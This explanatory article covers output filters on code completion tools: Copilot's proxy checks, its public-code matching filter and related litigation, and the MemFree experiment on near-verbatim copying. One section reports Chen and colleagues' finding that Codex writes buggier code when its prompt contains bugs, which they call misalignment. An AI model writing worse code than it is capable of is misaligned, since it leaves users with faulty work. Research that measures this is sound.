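# Output filters around code completion models

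## How completion tools filter what a code model writes

Code completion is a code editor feature that suggests the next stretch of code as a developer types. The suggestion appears at the cursor as faint "ghost text", and the developer can accept it with a keystroke, dismiss it or keep typing. GitHub Copilot, made by the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company GitHub, is the largest such service. It uses a completion model, a language model that continues the code at the cursor without any instruction from the developer.

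A code model continues bad code as readily as good code. It can reproduce someone else's function word for word, or write a database query that an attacker can exploit. Vendors have therefore added output filters, which check each suggestion after the model generates it and drop, shorten or label it before or as the user sees it.

### Why the model imitates its context

A language model learns to predict the next token, a fragment of a word or a symbol, from the text before it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants first powered Copilot. They further trained a general language model on 159 GB of Python files from public GitHub repositories. Their data filters removed files that looked auto-generated or had very long lines, but did not test whether the code worked. Codex also imitated unwanted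 parts of its training data. For example, a version that wrote docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of functions, wrote "I just found this function online".

A plain next-token model can use only the text before the cursor, but in an editor there is usually code after it too. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* by changing only the training data. They cut a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, put a marker token at the start of each piece, and moved the middle to the end. The model trains on the rearranged document in the ordinary way, so it learns to predict the middle from both the prefix and the suffix. In the editor, the tool sends the code above the cursor, then the code below it, then the marker that opens the middle. The model writes until it produces an end-of-text token, which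 signals that the new code has joined up with the suffix. Bavarian and colleagues found that models of eight sizes learned to do this without getting worse at ordinary left-to-right prediction. GitHub moved Copilot to fill-in-the-middle in early 2023.

The basic format has no place for a request. The model receives the code and comments on either side of a gap, and its training has favoured text that plausibly fills it. If the surrounding text contains mistakes, a plausible completion may well contain some too.

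Chen and colleagues tested this on Codex in 2021. They used 158 short Python problems, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. For 30 of the problems they wrote an extra solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character, that let the code run but gave a wrong answer. Codex then attempted all 158 problems with no examples, after three examples with correct solutions, and after three with buggy solutions. Some prompts also included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. No problem appeared among its own examples.

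Codex wrote buggy code more often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. A comment in the prompt helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than with correct ones.

Chen and colleagues interpreted this as misalignment, meaning that the model could write better code but did not. Another possible explanation is that buggy prompts are unusual inputs that make the model perform worse. They thought this was a minor factor because GitHub holds plenty of poor code and they had picked common kinds of bug, but they did not measure its effect. They also assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning could teach the model to recognise the instruction comment. For anyone building a filter, the behaviour matters more than its cause, and it is the same under either explanation. These were 2021 models with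 at most 12 billion parameters, but later work such as *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes the same tendency in newer ones.

Even without insecure examples in the prompt, Codex frequently chose clearly insecure settings, such as RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, when Chen and colleagues prompted it to call cryptographic libraries. Larger models did not reliably do this less often. Chen and colleagues listed "filtering of outputs" among the possible remedies.

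Codex had little training beyond predicting text, so it mostly imitated its context. This is less true of Copilot's current models. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes fine-tuning on completion tasks, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards good suggestions. The rewards it lists cover quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance and helpfulness, but not security. GitHub could not simply use a heavily trained chat model, because chat models do poorly at fill-in-the-middle, repeating the code before the cursor or overwriting the code after it. The completion model has therefore had a good deal of training in being useful but, as far as GitHub has published, much less in writing safe code.

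### One request through Copilot

According to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), the Copilot extension tries to avoid sending a new request for each suggestion. It first checks whether the developer is typing what an earlier suggestion proposed. If not, it looks for a reusable suggestion in its cache, and then for a pending request from the previous keystroke. It builds a new prompt only if all these checks fail. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* lists the prompt's contents: the code before and after the cursor, the file's name and type, material from adjacent open tabs, and information about the project's structure, languages and frameworks.

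Salva, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, traces the rest of the route. The prompt travels to a proxy, an intermediate server that GitHub runs on Microsoft's cloud. There it goes through tests for toxic language, for relevance to software development, and for attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. A prompt that passes goes on to the model. The model's response comes back through the same proxy, which applies five checks:

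- Toxic language: hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
- Relevance: text that has nothing to do with code or software development.
- Code quality: obvious bugs and common vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection (user input that runs as a database command) and cross-site scripting (user input that runs as a script in another person's browser).
- Unique identifiers: email addresses, GitHub URLs, IP addresses and hard-coded credentials, meaning passwords or keys that sit directly in the source code.
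- Public code: suggestions longer than about 150 characters that match code in public GitHub repositories. Customers choose whether to turn this one on.

If a response fails any check, the proxy removes the offending part or discards the whole response. When it finds an identifier, it truncates the text. When a suggestion matches public code, it discards the suggestion and tries the next one in the queue. Responses that pass all five checks go back to the editor for display.

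Salva's guide is undated and covers Copilot's chat features as well as completion. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, which is more recent, gives a shorter list: harmful or offensive content, insecure code, and matches with public code, which the filter can now either block or label with a link to the source repository. The card adds that the model's system prompt, a standing instruction from the vendor, requires it to refuse requests that breach content policy. Neither document gives an error rate for any filter, and the card states, "Users assume all risks associated with generated code".

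Completion tools also hold back suggestions that pass the safety checks but that the developer probably won't want. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives figures for the cloud completion service of JetBrains, another maker of programming editors. Of the completions that still fitted the code by the time they were ready, JetBrains showed only a third, and developers accepted about 30% of those. A developer therefore rarely notices when a filter blocks one more suggestion, whereas a chat assistant that refuses a harmless question annoys the person who asked it.

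### Why vendors filter instead of retraining

Retraining a model is slow, and it often fails. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates over one summer for the Copilot model that predicts a developer's next edit, and none was good enough to replace the version in service. Those candidates were meant to be more useful; a vendor that also wants safer code has to find examples or ratings to train on. Chen and colleagues pointed out that most people cannot reliably write bug-free programs for a model to learn from. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), which presents a toolkit for putting checks around language models, argues that training in a restriction takes a large set of human ratings for each one, and that users cannot easily change the restriction afterwards. *SEALGuard* (2025) adds that safety training takes a lot of computing power and risks making a model less capable. Both papers are about conversational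 systems, but the same problems apply to code models.

A filter sits outside the model, so the vendor can add a pattern one week and remove it the next. The vendor can also let customers turn the filter on or off. GitHub lets the administrator of a large company turn on the public-code filter for every organisation in the company, or let each organisation decide for itself. A company worried about copyright and one that only publishes open-source code may want different settings, and training a separate model for each would be impractical.

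The filters also stay in place when GitHub replaces the model. GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) announced a new completion model in August of that year, and GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) records that the company had withdrawn GPT-4.1 from all of Copilot, including completion, by June 1, 2026. A new model does not inherit the old one's safety training, but the checks on the proxy remain. In Copilot's chat and agent features, customers can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and GitHub runs its filters for offensive content and public code on all of them. GitHub warns that one option, Kimi K2.7 Code from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, "may be less aligned than other Copilot models". It notes that its content filtering applies to this model but still advises customers to run their own evaluations before enabling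 it, which suggests that GitHub does not consider the filters sufficient on their own.

### The time limit

A filter on inline completions has very little time to run. Cheney (2024), in *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, puts the average response time below 200 milliseconds, which the network, the model and every check have to share. *SLA-Awareness for AI-assisted coding* (2025) notes that a suggestion has to keep pace with the developer's typing, and that a wait of several seconds defeats the purpose.

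Microsoft's engineers have redesigned a system for quite small savings in time. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes an earlier system of three models that could need up to four calls in a row before the editor showed anything. Merging two of the models cut the time to display by 6.77%. The team also moved the cursor's position to the end of the prompt so that the processing of the rest of the file could be reused from one keystroke to the next. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) observes that large models need expensive computing to answer quickly enough, which pushes vendors towards smaller ones.

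Under this limit, a filter that takes two seconds is useless, however accurate it is. A filter therefore cannot run the suggested code. It also cannot use most static analysis, which checks code for faults without running it, because the usual tools are designed for finished programs. GitHub's vulnerability filter uses a language model to approximate static analysis on code fragments.

Chen and colleagues' paper gives some idea of how much less a filter helps when it has no tests to run. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of their problems in a single attempt. When they generated 100 attempts and kept one that passed the problem's unit tests, small programs that compare a function's output with the right answer, it solved 77.5%. When they had no tests and kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, it solved 44.5%. Checking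 code after generation can help a great deal when there are right answers to compare against, but a tool completing code at the cursor has none, because nobody has yet written tests for the half-finished function.

### Measuring what gets through

Precision and recall measure how well a filter separates faulty suggestions from sound ones. Precision is the share of flagged suggestions that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty suggestions that the filter flags. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that flags only a few obvious faults may have perfect precision but poor recall.

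Neither number tells a developer how much of the code on the screen is still faulty. For that, let p be the fault rate, the share of the model's suggestions that are faulty before any filtering. Let r be the recall, and let f be the false-positive rate, the share of sound suggestions that the filter flags by mistake. If the filter drops whatever it flags, then

share of displayed suggestions still faulty = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

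The numerator, p(1 − r), is the share of suggestions that are faulty and that the filter misses. The denominator is the share of all suggestions that the developer sees, which is the numerator plus the sound suggestions that the filter lets through, (1 − p)(1 − f).

Suppose a filter catches 70% of faulty suggestions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them faulty, it removes 70 faulty ones and 45 sound ones. The developer sees the remaining 885, of which 30 (3.4%) are faulty. The next table applies the same hypothetical filter to three fault rates.

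| Fault rate before filtering (p) | Faulty among displayed suggestions | Precision of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 61% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 90% |

The filter's precision is highest in the bottom row, where it also lets through the most bad code. A vendor that publishes only precision therefore tells users little about how much bad code they will see. The table also shows why the Codex experiment matters for filtering. If buggy surrounding code makes a model write more bugs, then p is higher in a buggy code base than in a clean one, and the same filter lets more bugs through.

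Overblocking slightly raises the faulty share. When f rises and r stays the same, the filter removes more sound suggestions from the denominator, but the number of faulty suggestions does not change. If r and f are equal, the filter does no better than chance and the expression reduces to p.

The formula doesn't account for replacements, but Copilot often replaces a dropped suggestion with another one for the same prompt. If the prompt caused the fault in the first suggestion, the replacement is also more likely than average to be faulty, so the true share can be higher than one calculated from the average fault rate.

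All three inputs also depend on what counts as a fault. A filter built to recognise SQL injection has a recall of zero for the off-by-one errors in Chen and colleagues' prompts. For bugs like those, the share of faulty completions the developer sees is the same as the share the model produced, or slightly higher.

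## GitHub Copilot's filter for suggestions that match public code

The public-code filter exists because reusing code from public repositories can breach its licence. Most open-source licences allow reuse on certain conditions, usually attribution, which means keeping the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence text with any copy. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also generally requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to release the program's source code under the GPL. A completion model usually reproduces code without its licence, so a developer who accepts a copied function may not know that any conditions apply.

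### How the filter works

GitHub describes the filter in its documentation on code referencing, and Salva adds some detail. A check has four steps:

1. The filter removes whitespace, such as spaces and tabs, so that a copy with different indentation still matches.
2. It takes the suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters.
3. It searches for that text in an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com.
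4. If it finds a match, the customer's setting decides what happens. Under "Block", Copilot discards the suggestion and tries the next one in the queue. Under "Allow", Copilot shows the suggestion and, if the developer accepts it, logs where the matching code is and what licence it has.

The two accounts differ on the 150 characters. Salva applies the limit to the suggestion alone, while the documentation counts the surrounding code as well. This matters for short completions. In late 2022 GitHub's *Preview* gave the example of a line of JavaScript that appears in thousands of files using React, a library for building web pages:

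`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

The line has 62 characters without spaces, so a filter that checked only the suggestion would let it through. If the filter also checks the surrounding code, the same line can trigger a match when that code is standard too.

It is also unclear how exact a match has to be. GitHub says on its settings page that Block hides a match "or a near match", but does not define a near match there. Exact matching would miss a copy with one renamed variable.

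When GitHub introduced code referencing in 2023, it allowed 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files for matching code. That is at most about a tenth of Copilot's usual response time.

A match means that a public GitHub repository contains the same text. It doesn't show that the model memorised the text, because the filter's index covers those repositories and not the model's training data. A model can write the same ten lines as a programmer independently, just as two programmers can. The filter treats coincidental matches like copies, which is reasonable if the aim is to avoid disputes, because the owner of the older code won't know whether the model copied it.

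### From blocking to showing the source

The version that GitHub released in June 2022 could only block matching suggestions. A few months later, in *Preview*, GitHub acknowledged that blocking did not suit every case. It promised a list of similar public code for any fragment that Copilot suggested, and said developers would be able to sort the list by licence or date. GitHub released this feature, called code referencing, in private beta in August 2023 and later made it generally available for completions and chat, starting with the VS Code editor.

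GitHub gave several reasons for showing a match instead of silently dropping the suggestion. A developer who sees the match might want to credit the author, study how other projects solved the same problem, or, if the code belongs to an open-source library, install the library instead of pasting in a piece of it.

Code referencing can list the places where a fragment appears, but it can't identify who wrote it first, so the developer may still not know whom to credit. GitHub found that matching code frequently appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, often under different and sometimes conflicting licences. People were copying code without attribution long before Copilot. GitHub cites research on Java projects that found up to 11% of repositories may contain code resembling answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, nearly always without credit. A study of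 Python code found many matches too generic to trace to an original.

GitHub suggests a simple test of the feature, in which the developer creates a JavaScript file, types the opening of a function called `fizzBuzz` and accepts Copilot's suggestion. Fizz buzz is a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces multiples of three and five with words, and thousands of people have put their solutions online. GitHub's sample log entry for this test lists two matching files, one under the GPL and one for which GitHub found no licence. It is not obvious what a developer who takes the entry seriously should do next.

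Many developers will never see the log entry that lists matching public code. The 2023 beta showed a notification in the editor, but the current instructions for completions refer developers to a log. In VS Code, they have to open the output window and select the right log from a menu. In JetBrains editors, they open the editor's general log file and search for "Public Code References". Copilot's chat feature makes references easier to see by putting a note with a link below the answer. Completions also get a reference only after the developer accepts them, which is too late to affect the decision unless the developer goes back and checks.

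Amazon and Google have built similar features. Amazon's CodeWhisperer completion tool launched in 2022 with a reference tracker, which flagged suggestions that resembled open-source code in the training data and gave the code's repository and licence. Google's Gemini Code Assist cites its source when it quotes existing code at length, and customers can choose to block such suggestions instead.

### What the filter does not check

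GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so code published last week may not be in it. The index also excludes code that its owner deleted before GitHub built the current version, even if a model learned from that code. A reference may also link to a file that has since moved or disappeared.

The index also leaves out private repositories and everything hosted outside GitHub. Salva describes the training data as text and code from publicly available sources, "including" public GitHub repositories, which implies that some of it came from elsewhere. The filter will not find code that a model reproduces from another website if nobody has put a copy on GitHub.

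GitHub does not check code that the developer wrote or suggestions that the developer has altered. A password or access key that the model has memorised is usually far too short to trigger a match by itself.

Some Copilot products cannot block suggestions that match public code. GitHub says that Block works in "most" of them, but its settings page does not list the exceptions. Elsewhere, GitHub has named one exception, the coding agent, which it now calls Copilot cloud agent. A developer assigns this agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug, and it works in the background until it can propose a set of changes. In February 2026, GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the agent would highlight matching code in its session logs and link to the original. Even if a company has set its policy to Block, the agent only highlights and links to the matching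 code, without removing it. GitHub's documentation from June 2026 still describes only this logging for the agent.

The missing block mode probably matters more for an agent than it would for completions. A developer using completions sees each suggestion and decides whether to keep it. An agent may write several files before anyone looks, and a reviewer who reads only the proposed changes will not see the highlighted matches, which are in the session log. An agent also creates new files, and GitHub's research found that copying is most common at the start of a file.

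### GitHub's 2021 study of copied suggestions

Before the filter existed, GitHub (2021) published a study by Albert Ziegler, one of its machine-learning engineers, on how often Copilot quotes code from its training data. Nearly 300 GitHub and Microsoft employees had used an early version in their daily work. The study covered all 453,780 Python suggestions they received up to May 7, 2021. These spanned 396 "user weeks", each a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python code.

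Ziegler first ran an automatic search for overlaps with the training code. It ignored spaces and line breaks and split the rest into "words", counting each bracket or punctuation mark as a word. A suggestion went on to the next stage if it shared at least 60 consecutive words (about six average lines) with the training code. Code the user had already typed counted towards the 60, because Copilot might have helped to write that too.

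The search left 473 suggestions, which Ziegler sorted by hand with some help from other developers. Many were near repeats that Copilot had offered after the user typed another line. Removing these left 185, of which Ziegler set aside 144 as uninteresting. These were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers or the Greek alphabet, or routine code that most programmers would write in much the same way. Ziegler called the remaining 41 cases recitations.

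| Stage | Suggestions left | Share of all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All Python suggestions in the trial | 453,780 | 100% |
| At least 60 words in common with training code | 473 | 0.10% |
| Repeats removed | 185 | 0.04% |
| Recitations | 41 | 0.009% |

This works out to one recitation every 10 user weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13 weeks. Ziegler acknowledged that the last step depends on judgement. The helpers were unsure about 34 cases, and GitHub released the data so others could sort it differently.

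All 41 recited passages appeared in at least 10 different files, and 35 of them appeared in more than a hundred. Training used each file only once, so the model could memorize a passage only if many files contained it. The most common recited passage was the text of the GPL, which appeared more than 700,000 times in the training data and which Copilot once suggested as the start of an empty file.

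The 41 suggestions also tended to come early in a file, when the model had little context. In one case, Copilot reproduced coursework for a robotics class that students had uploaded in several variations. Once a file contains enough code of its own, the most likely continuation is specific to that file. After the trial, GitHub made Copilot require a minimum amount of content in the file before suggesting anything, which would have prevented some of the 41.

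In the study, about 17% of the 473 suggestions flagged by the search were recitations, a share that seems to include repeats. The search's precision at detecting recitations was therefore roughly 17%, and most of what it flagged was boilerplate. Ziegler did not measure recall, which would have required looking for copies among the 453,307 suggestions that the search did not flag. Ziegler also noted that some copies with an obvious source were hard for the search to detect.

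Ziegler proposed telling developers when a suggestion overlapped with the training code and where the original was, so that they could credit it or decide not to use it. A year later, GitHub released a cruder option that blocked matching suggestions, and after another year it released a beta of what Ziegler had proposed.

### What an average match rate hides

GitHub's more recent figures are higher than the 0.1% from the 2021 study, which early commentary such as TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?* used. Salva puts matches at about 1% of suggestions, and GitHub's documentation puts them at less than 1%. These figures come from a different test, so they do not show that copying has increased tenfold. Ziegler looked only at Python, required about six lines of overlap and compared suggestions with the training data. The filter covers other languages, works on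 about 150 characters and searches every public repository. GitHub does not explain in either document how it arrived at 1%, so readers cannot separate the effect of the looser test from any change in the models.

The average also combines situations with very different match rates. According to GitHub, matches almost never occur inside an existing application and are far more common in an empty or nearly empty file. GitHub has not published the two rates separately, but suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 suggestions appear in nearly empty files and that 8 of those match public code, while 2 of the other 950 do. The overall rate would be 1%, but it would be 16% in the nearly empty files and 0.2% everywhere else. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular developer will see a match. A student who starts a new exercise every day could see matches regularly,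 while someone maintaining an old banking system might go months without one.

Even a low match rate can produce many matching suggestions. In the 2021 trial, each user received about 1,150 Python suggestions in an active week. If 1% of those matched public code, each user would see 11 or 12 matches a week, and a company with a thousand developers would see more than 11,000, though developers would accept only some of them.

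On the other hand, the rate overstates the problem if most matches are like the ones that Ziegler set aside. A list of prime numbers counts as a match, as does the standard code for starting a React application, but nobody is likely to sue over either. A company's lawyers would want to know what share of accepted suggestions copy a substantial piece of someone's original work, which GitHub's published rates do not show.

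### What blocking costs developers

Blocking is easier to notice in chat than in inline completions. *Disabled "Suggestions Matching Public Code"*, a guide by samqbush for people whose employers have turned on Block, lists ordinary requests that work badly and suggests other wordings.

A request to generate a `pom.xml`, the file that tells Maven, a build tool for Java, how to assemble a project, is likely to produce a match because these files follow a fixed format and look much alike. Adding "without using public code" to the request does not help, according to the guide. The model has no access to the index, so it can't check which wording would match. It does help to ask for the file in pieces, starting with a version that leaves out the sections on dependencies (the other software that the project needs) and building, then requesting each of those sections separately.

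The guide also warns against asking Copilot how good the code in a file is, because Copilot may respond by writing improved code, which can then match public code. It suggests rewording the question to tell Copilot not to provide improvements, though users who ask the question probably want them.

Completions appear to have the same problem. GitHub recommends the fizz buzz test because Copilot's answer will typically match public code. With Block on, Copilot would have to discard that answer and look for a less common way to write a very simple program. For routine code, the common version is usually the easiest for other programmers to read.

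The guide offers practical advice but gives no figures for how often Copilot blocks an answer. GitHub's match rates don't measure this either, since they cover suggestions in general, and people often use chat specifically to create a new file from scratch.

### The filter as a condition of legal protection

Many companies turn on Block mainly for the indemnity, a promise by the vendor to deal with legal claims that arise from the product. Microsoft says on a developer blog that it will defend customers in court if they face copyright claims over unmodified Copilot suggestions. According to Microsoft's training module *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, organisations on the Business and Enterprise plans must block matching suggestions to activate this protection.

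Terms.Law's *Can a Copilot suggestion put GPL code into my proprietary project?*, an automated reading of GitHub's terms, concludes that GitHub's duty to defend a customer depends on whether the customer's agreement provides for it, as agreements with organisations do. An individual subscriber can therefore set the filter to Block and still have no indemnity. According to the same reading, the terms make customers responsible for the suggestions they use, and a licence such as the GPL still applies to copied code however it reached the developer.

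Requiring Block for the indemnity makes commercial sense because Microsoft then mostly covers copies that the filter misses, which should be rarer and harder for an owner to find. But the requirement is awkward for customers. GitHub built code referencing because some developers would rather see a match than lose it, yet a company that needs the indemnity has to choose Block, which hides both the suggestion and its source.

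The indemnity may also be narrower in practice, because the promise on Microsoft's blog covers unmodified suggestions and developers often change a suggestion after accepting it. It is unclear how a requirement to block matches applies to the cloud agent, which cannot block them. A company that relies on the indemnity would need to settle both points in its contract before letting agents write much of its code.

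### *Doe v. GitHub*

In 2022, a group of programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub filed a proposed class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code almost word for word without the copyright notice or licence. Both the filter and the match rate became part of their case.

Their main surviving claim was under section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), rather than for copyright infringement as such. Among other things, the section prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence terms. The programmers argued that Copilot violated it by producing their code without that information.

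After Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court dismissed this claim once, the programmers added the filter to their complaint. They argued that a user who left the filter off might see an identical match of 150 characters. According to Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*, Tigar found that the new allegations "fare no better", because the programmers had not identified a single identical copy of any work. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) explains that Tigar read the law as covering only identical copies. An exact 150-character match can still be a small excerpt from a much longer program. Tigar let the programmers' contract claims go ahead.

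Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that on September 27, 2024, Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal the DMCA ruling before the rest of the case ended. The question for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, was whether the law applies only to identical copies.

In *Appellants' Reply Brief*, the programmers' lawyers (Saveri, Young and colleagues, 2025) called the filter "a clear admission" that the models reproduce other people's code, since it finds the matches and even links to the missing licence information. The filter does show that GitHub expected some suggestions to match public code, which GitHub had been reporting since 2021, but this falls short of an admission because a match can also be a coincidence or boilerplate. OpenAI argued that the filter made exact matches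 "even less likely", and the lawyers replied that customers can leave it off.

The programmers also needed the match rate because a plaintiff in federal court has to show an actual injury or a substantial risk of one. GitHub's lawyers dismissed the risk as a "probabilistic estimate". Saveri and colleagues answered by multiplying GitHub's 1% match rate by Copilot's 400 million requests a day, which gives more than 1.4 billion matches a year. The arithmetic is right, but the total overstates how many copies reach developers, because not every request produces a suggestion that someone sees and some customers block matches. The figure also covers matches with anyone's public code, while the programmers had to show a risk to their own.

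GitHub objected on this ground, arguing that the programmers had not shown that their code appears often enough for the model to pick it up as a pattern. Ziegler's study gives the objection some support, since every recitation it found came from code that appeared in at least 10 files. GitHub and OpenAI also complained that the programmers got their examples by prompting Copilot with their own code, which ordinary users would be unlikely to do. Giving the model the opening lines of a particular function strongly encourages it to produce the rest. The programmers' lawyers replied that developers routinely give Copilot existing functions to complete, and that the tests revealed violations rather than causing them.

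A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* on September 16, 2026, in an opinion by Miller (2026). The panel found that the programmers could bring the claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But it upheld the dismissal because, on the programmers' own account of how Copilot works, the tool creates a new work that never contained the copyright information, rather than removing that information from a copy of an existing work.

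The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices while preparing the code for training. The panel declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it earlier in the case. The ruling therefore does not decide whether removing notices from training data would violate section 1202(b).

The ruling makes it harder to sue over missing attribution alone, but it does not declare copied suggestions lawful. CCIA, a technology industry association, had filed a brief supporting GitHub. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) welcomed the decision but cautioned that it is no "blanket defense" for AI-generated code. A close similarity between two works can still be evidence that someone removed the copyright information from a copy. An owner can also still sue for ordinary copyright infringement, which does not depend on a missing notice and is the kind of claim that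 Microsoft's indemnity is meant to cover.

The programmers had sought a court order that would have required Copilot to include the copyright information whenever it reproduced their code. Code referencing already provides some of this information, but only for matches to code in its index. For completions, the customer must also have chosen Allow and the developer must have accepted the suggestion. The programmers' two contract claims remain, alleging that all the companies breached open-source licences and that GitHub sold the licensed code.

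## An experiment with a filter that blocks every exact copy

GitHub does not publish the exact rules its Copilot filter uses to match code, so when Copilot suggests a near copy of public code, outsiders can't tell whether the filter is faulty or matching text is the wrong test. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* by building their own filter. It blocks every exact copy of the text it stores, so any near copies that still get through show the limits of exact matching.

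Memorisation is verbatim when a model reproduces training text exactly, and approximate when it reproduces the text with small changes. A filter that searches for exact matches catches only verbatim memorisation.

### Rejecting whole outputs and MemFree decoding

The simplest filter waits until the model has finished, then searches the training data for the output. If it finds a match, it discards the output and the model generates another. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring, and they presumed that Copilot's filter worked similarly.

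Retrying works badly when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage. At 99%, it will need 100 attempts on average to write anything else. Searching for the whole output also misses text that starts as a copy and then differs from the original.

Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks each token before the model writes it. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. If p is the text so far and t is a candidate for the next token, MemFree changes the scores as follows:

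new score of t = −∞ if the last n tokens of p + t occur in the training data; otherwise the old score

A token with a score of −∞ has a probability of zero, so the model has to choose another one. It does not have to start again, and the parts of the output that were already original stay the same.

Here is a small invented example with n = 4. Suppose the training data contains this line of Python, which adds up the prices in a shopping cart:

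`for item in cart: total += item.price`

The model has memorised the line and has already written `for item in`. The table shows what happens next.

| Model's first choice | Last four tokens if it writes that | In the training data? | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cart` | `for item in cart` | Yes | `basket` |
| `:` | `item in basket :` | No | `:` |
| `total` | `in basket : total` | No | `total` |
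| `+=` | `basket : total +=` | No | `+=` |
| `item` | `: total += item` | Yes | `(` |
| `item` | `total += ( item` | No | `item` |
| `.` | `+= ( item .` | No | `.` |
| `price` | `( item . price` | No | `price` |
| `)` | `item . price )` | No | `)` |

The result is `for item in basket: total += (item.price)`. It shares no run of four tokens with the original but keeps nine of the original ten tokens in the same order. No window that includes `basket` can match, so after writing that word the model can keep copying until it drops out of the window. With n = 10, as in the experiments, the model can copy nine tokens after each one it changes.

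The example also shows a risk specific to code. If the rest of the program calls the list `cart`, the new line will not run.

### How a Bloom filter makes the lookup fast

MemFree needs a lookup for almost every token, and the training data in this experiment was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 GB of text and code. Ippolito and colleagues therefore used a Bloom filter, which compactly records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

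A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns it into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program computes its positions again. If any of the bits is 0, the n-gram is definitely not in the set. If they are all 1, it probably is, but other n-grams may have set those bits by coincidence. The filter therefore catches every n-gram that was added to it but sometimes flags others.

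For N n-grams and a false-positive rate of q, the number of bits m and the number of hash functions k are:

m = −N ln(q) / (ln 2)²

k = (m / N) ln 2

At the 1% rate they used, this works out to 9.6 bits per n-gram and, after rounding up, seven hash functions. The number of bits does not depend on the length of the n-gram.

Storing every 10-gram in the Pile would have taken 40.5 GB. The filter in the experiments needed only 1.6 GB because it held only 10-grams that appeared at least 10 times, about 1.3 billion of them if each took 9.6 bits. It left out rarer 10-grams because models are much less likely to memorise them, and the guarantee against misses does not cover those 10-grams.

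One processor core ran 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, and a 50-token output needed 42 lookups on average. That would fit easily into the roughly 200 milliseconds that a completion tool has for a whole request. But MemFree needs access to the training data and control over how the model picks tokens, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

### What still got through

The experiments used GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Ippolito and colleagues took 30,000 passages from the Pile, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 with the original. Without a filter, the largest model continued more than 12,000 of the passages word for word. With MemFree, it did so for four, all of which appeared fewer than 10 times in the Pile and so were not in the Bloom filter. The 30,000 passages came from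 a set chosen to include a lot of heavily duplicated text, so the unfiltered result is a poor measure of how often the model would copy in ordinary use.

To count near copies as well, the researchers used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that compares the runs of one to four words in two texts. Identical texts score 1. They counted an output as approximately memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the original. One passage that scored 0.79 differed from its source mainly in missing a word and having "a product" instead of "the product".

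By this measure, counting only exact copies missed up to half of the memorised outputs when no filter was running. The researchers chose the threshold by reading examples. Every output they read above it was clearly memorised, and so were some below it. They still warned that the measure could overcount or undercount memorised outputs.

MemFree reduced near copying. Passages that the model would otherwise have copied came out much less similar to the original, and the average score stayed at around 0.6 for models of every size. Pythia, another model family trained on the Pile, produced more near copies than GPT-Neo, and the filter worked slightly less well on it.

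But most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens to pass, and some of the changes were trivial. The model wrote "Wildife" for "Wildlife", turned "claim" into "claims", made a capital letter lowercase, or used "answered" instead of its first choice, "said". In a table of hexadecimal constants from a program, it added a letter to one constant and left out a space, and the output had a BLEU score of 0.93. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers like this. In 0.16% of cases, the filter made the output noticeably more similar to the original.

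This can be explained without assuming that the model intends to evade the filter. When MemFree removes the most likely token, the next most likely is often a variant spelling or a synonym. The model outputs that token and then continues the memorised passage, which the preceding text still strongly predicts.

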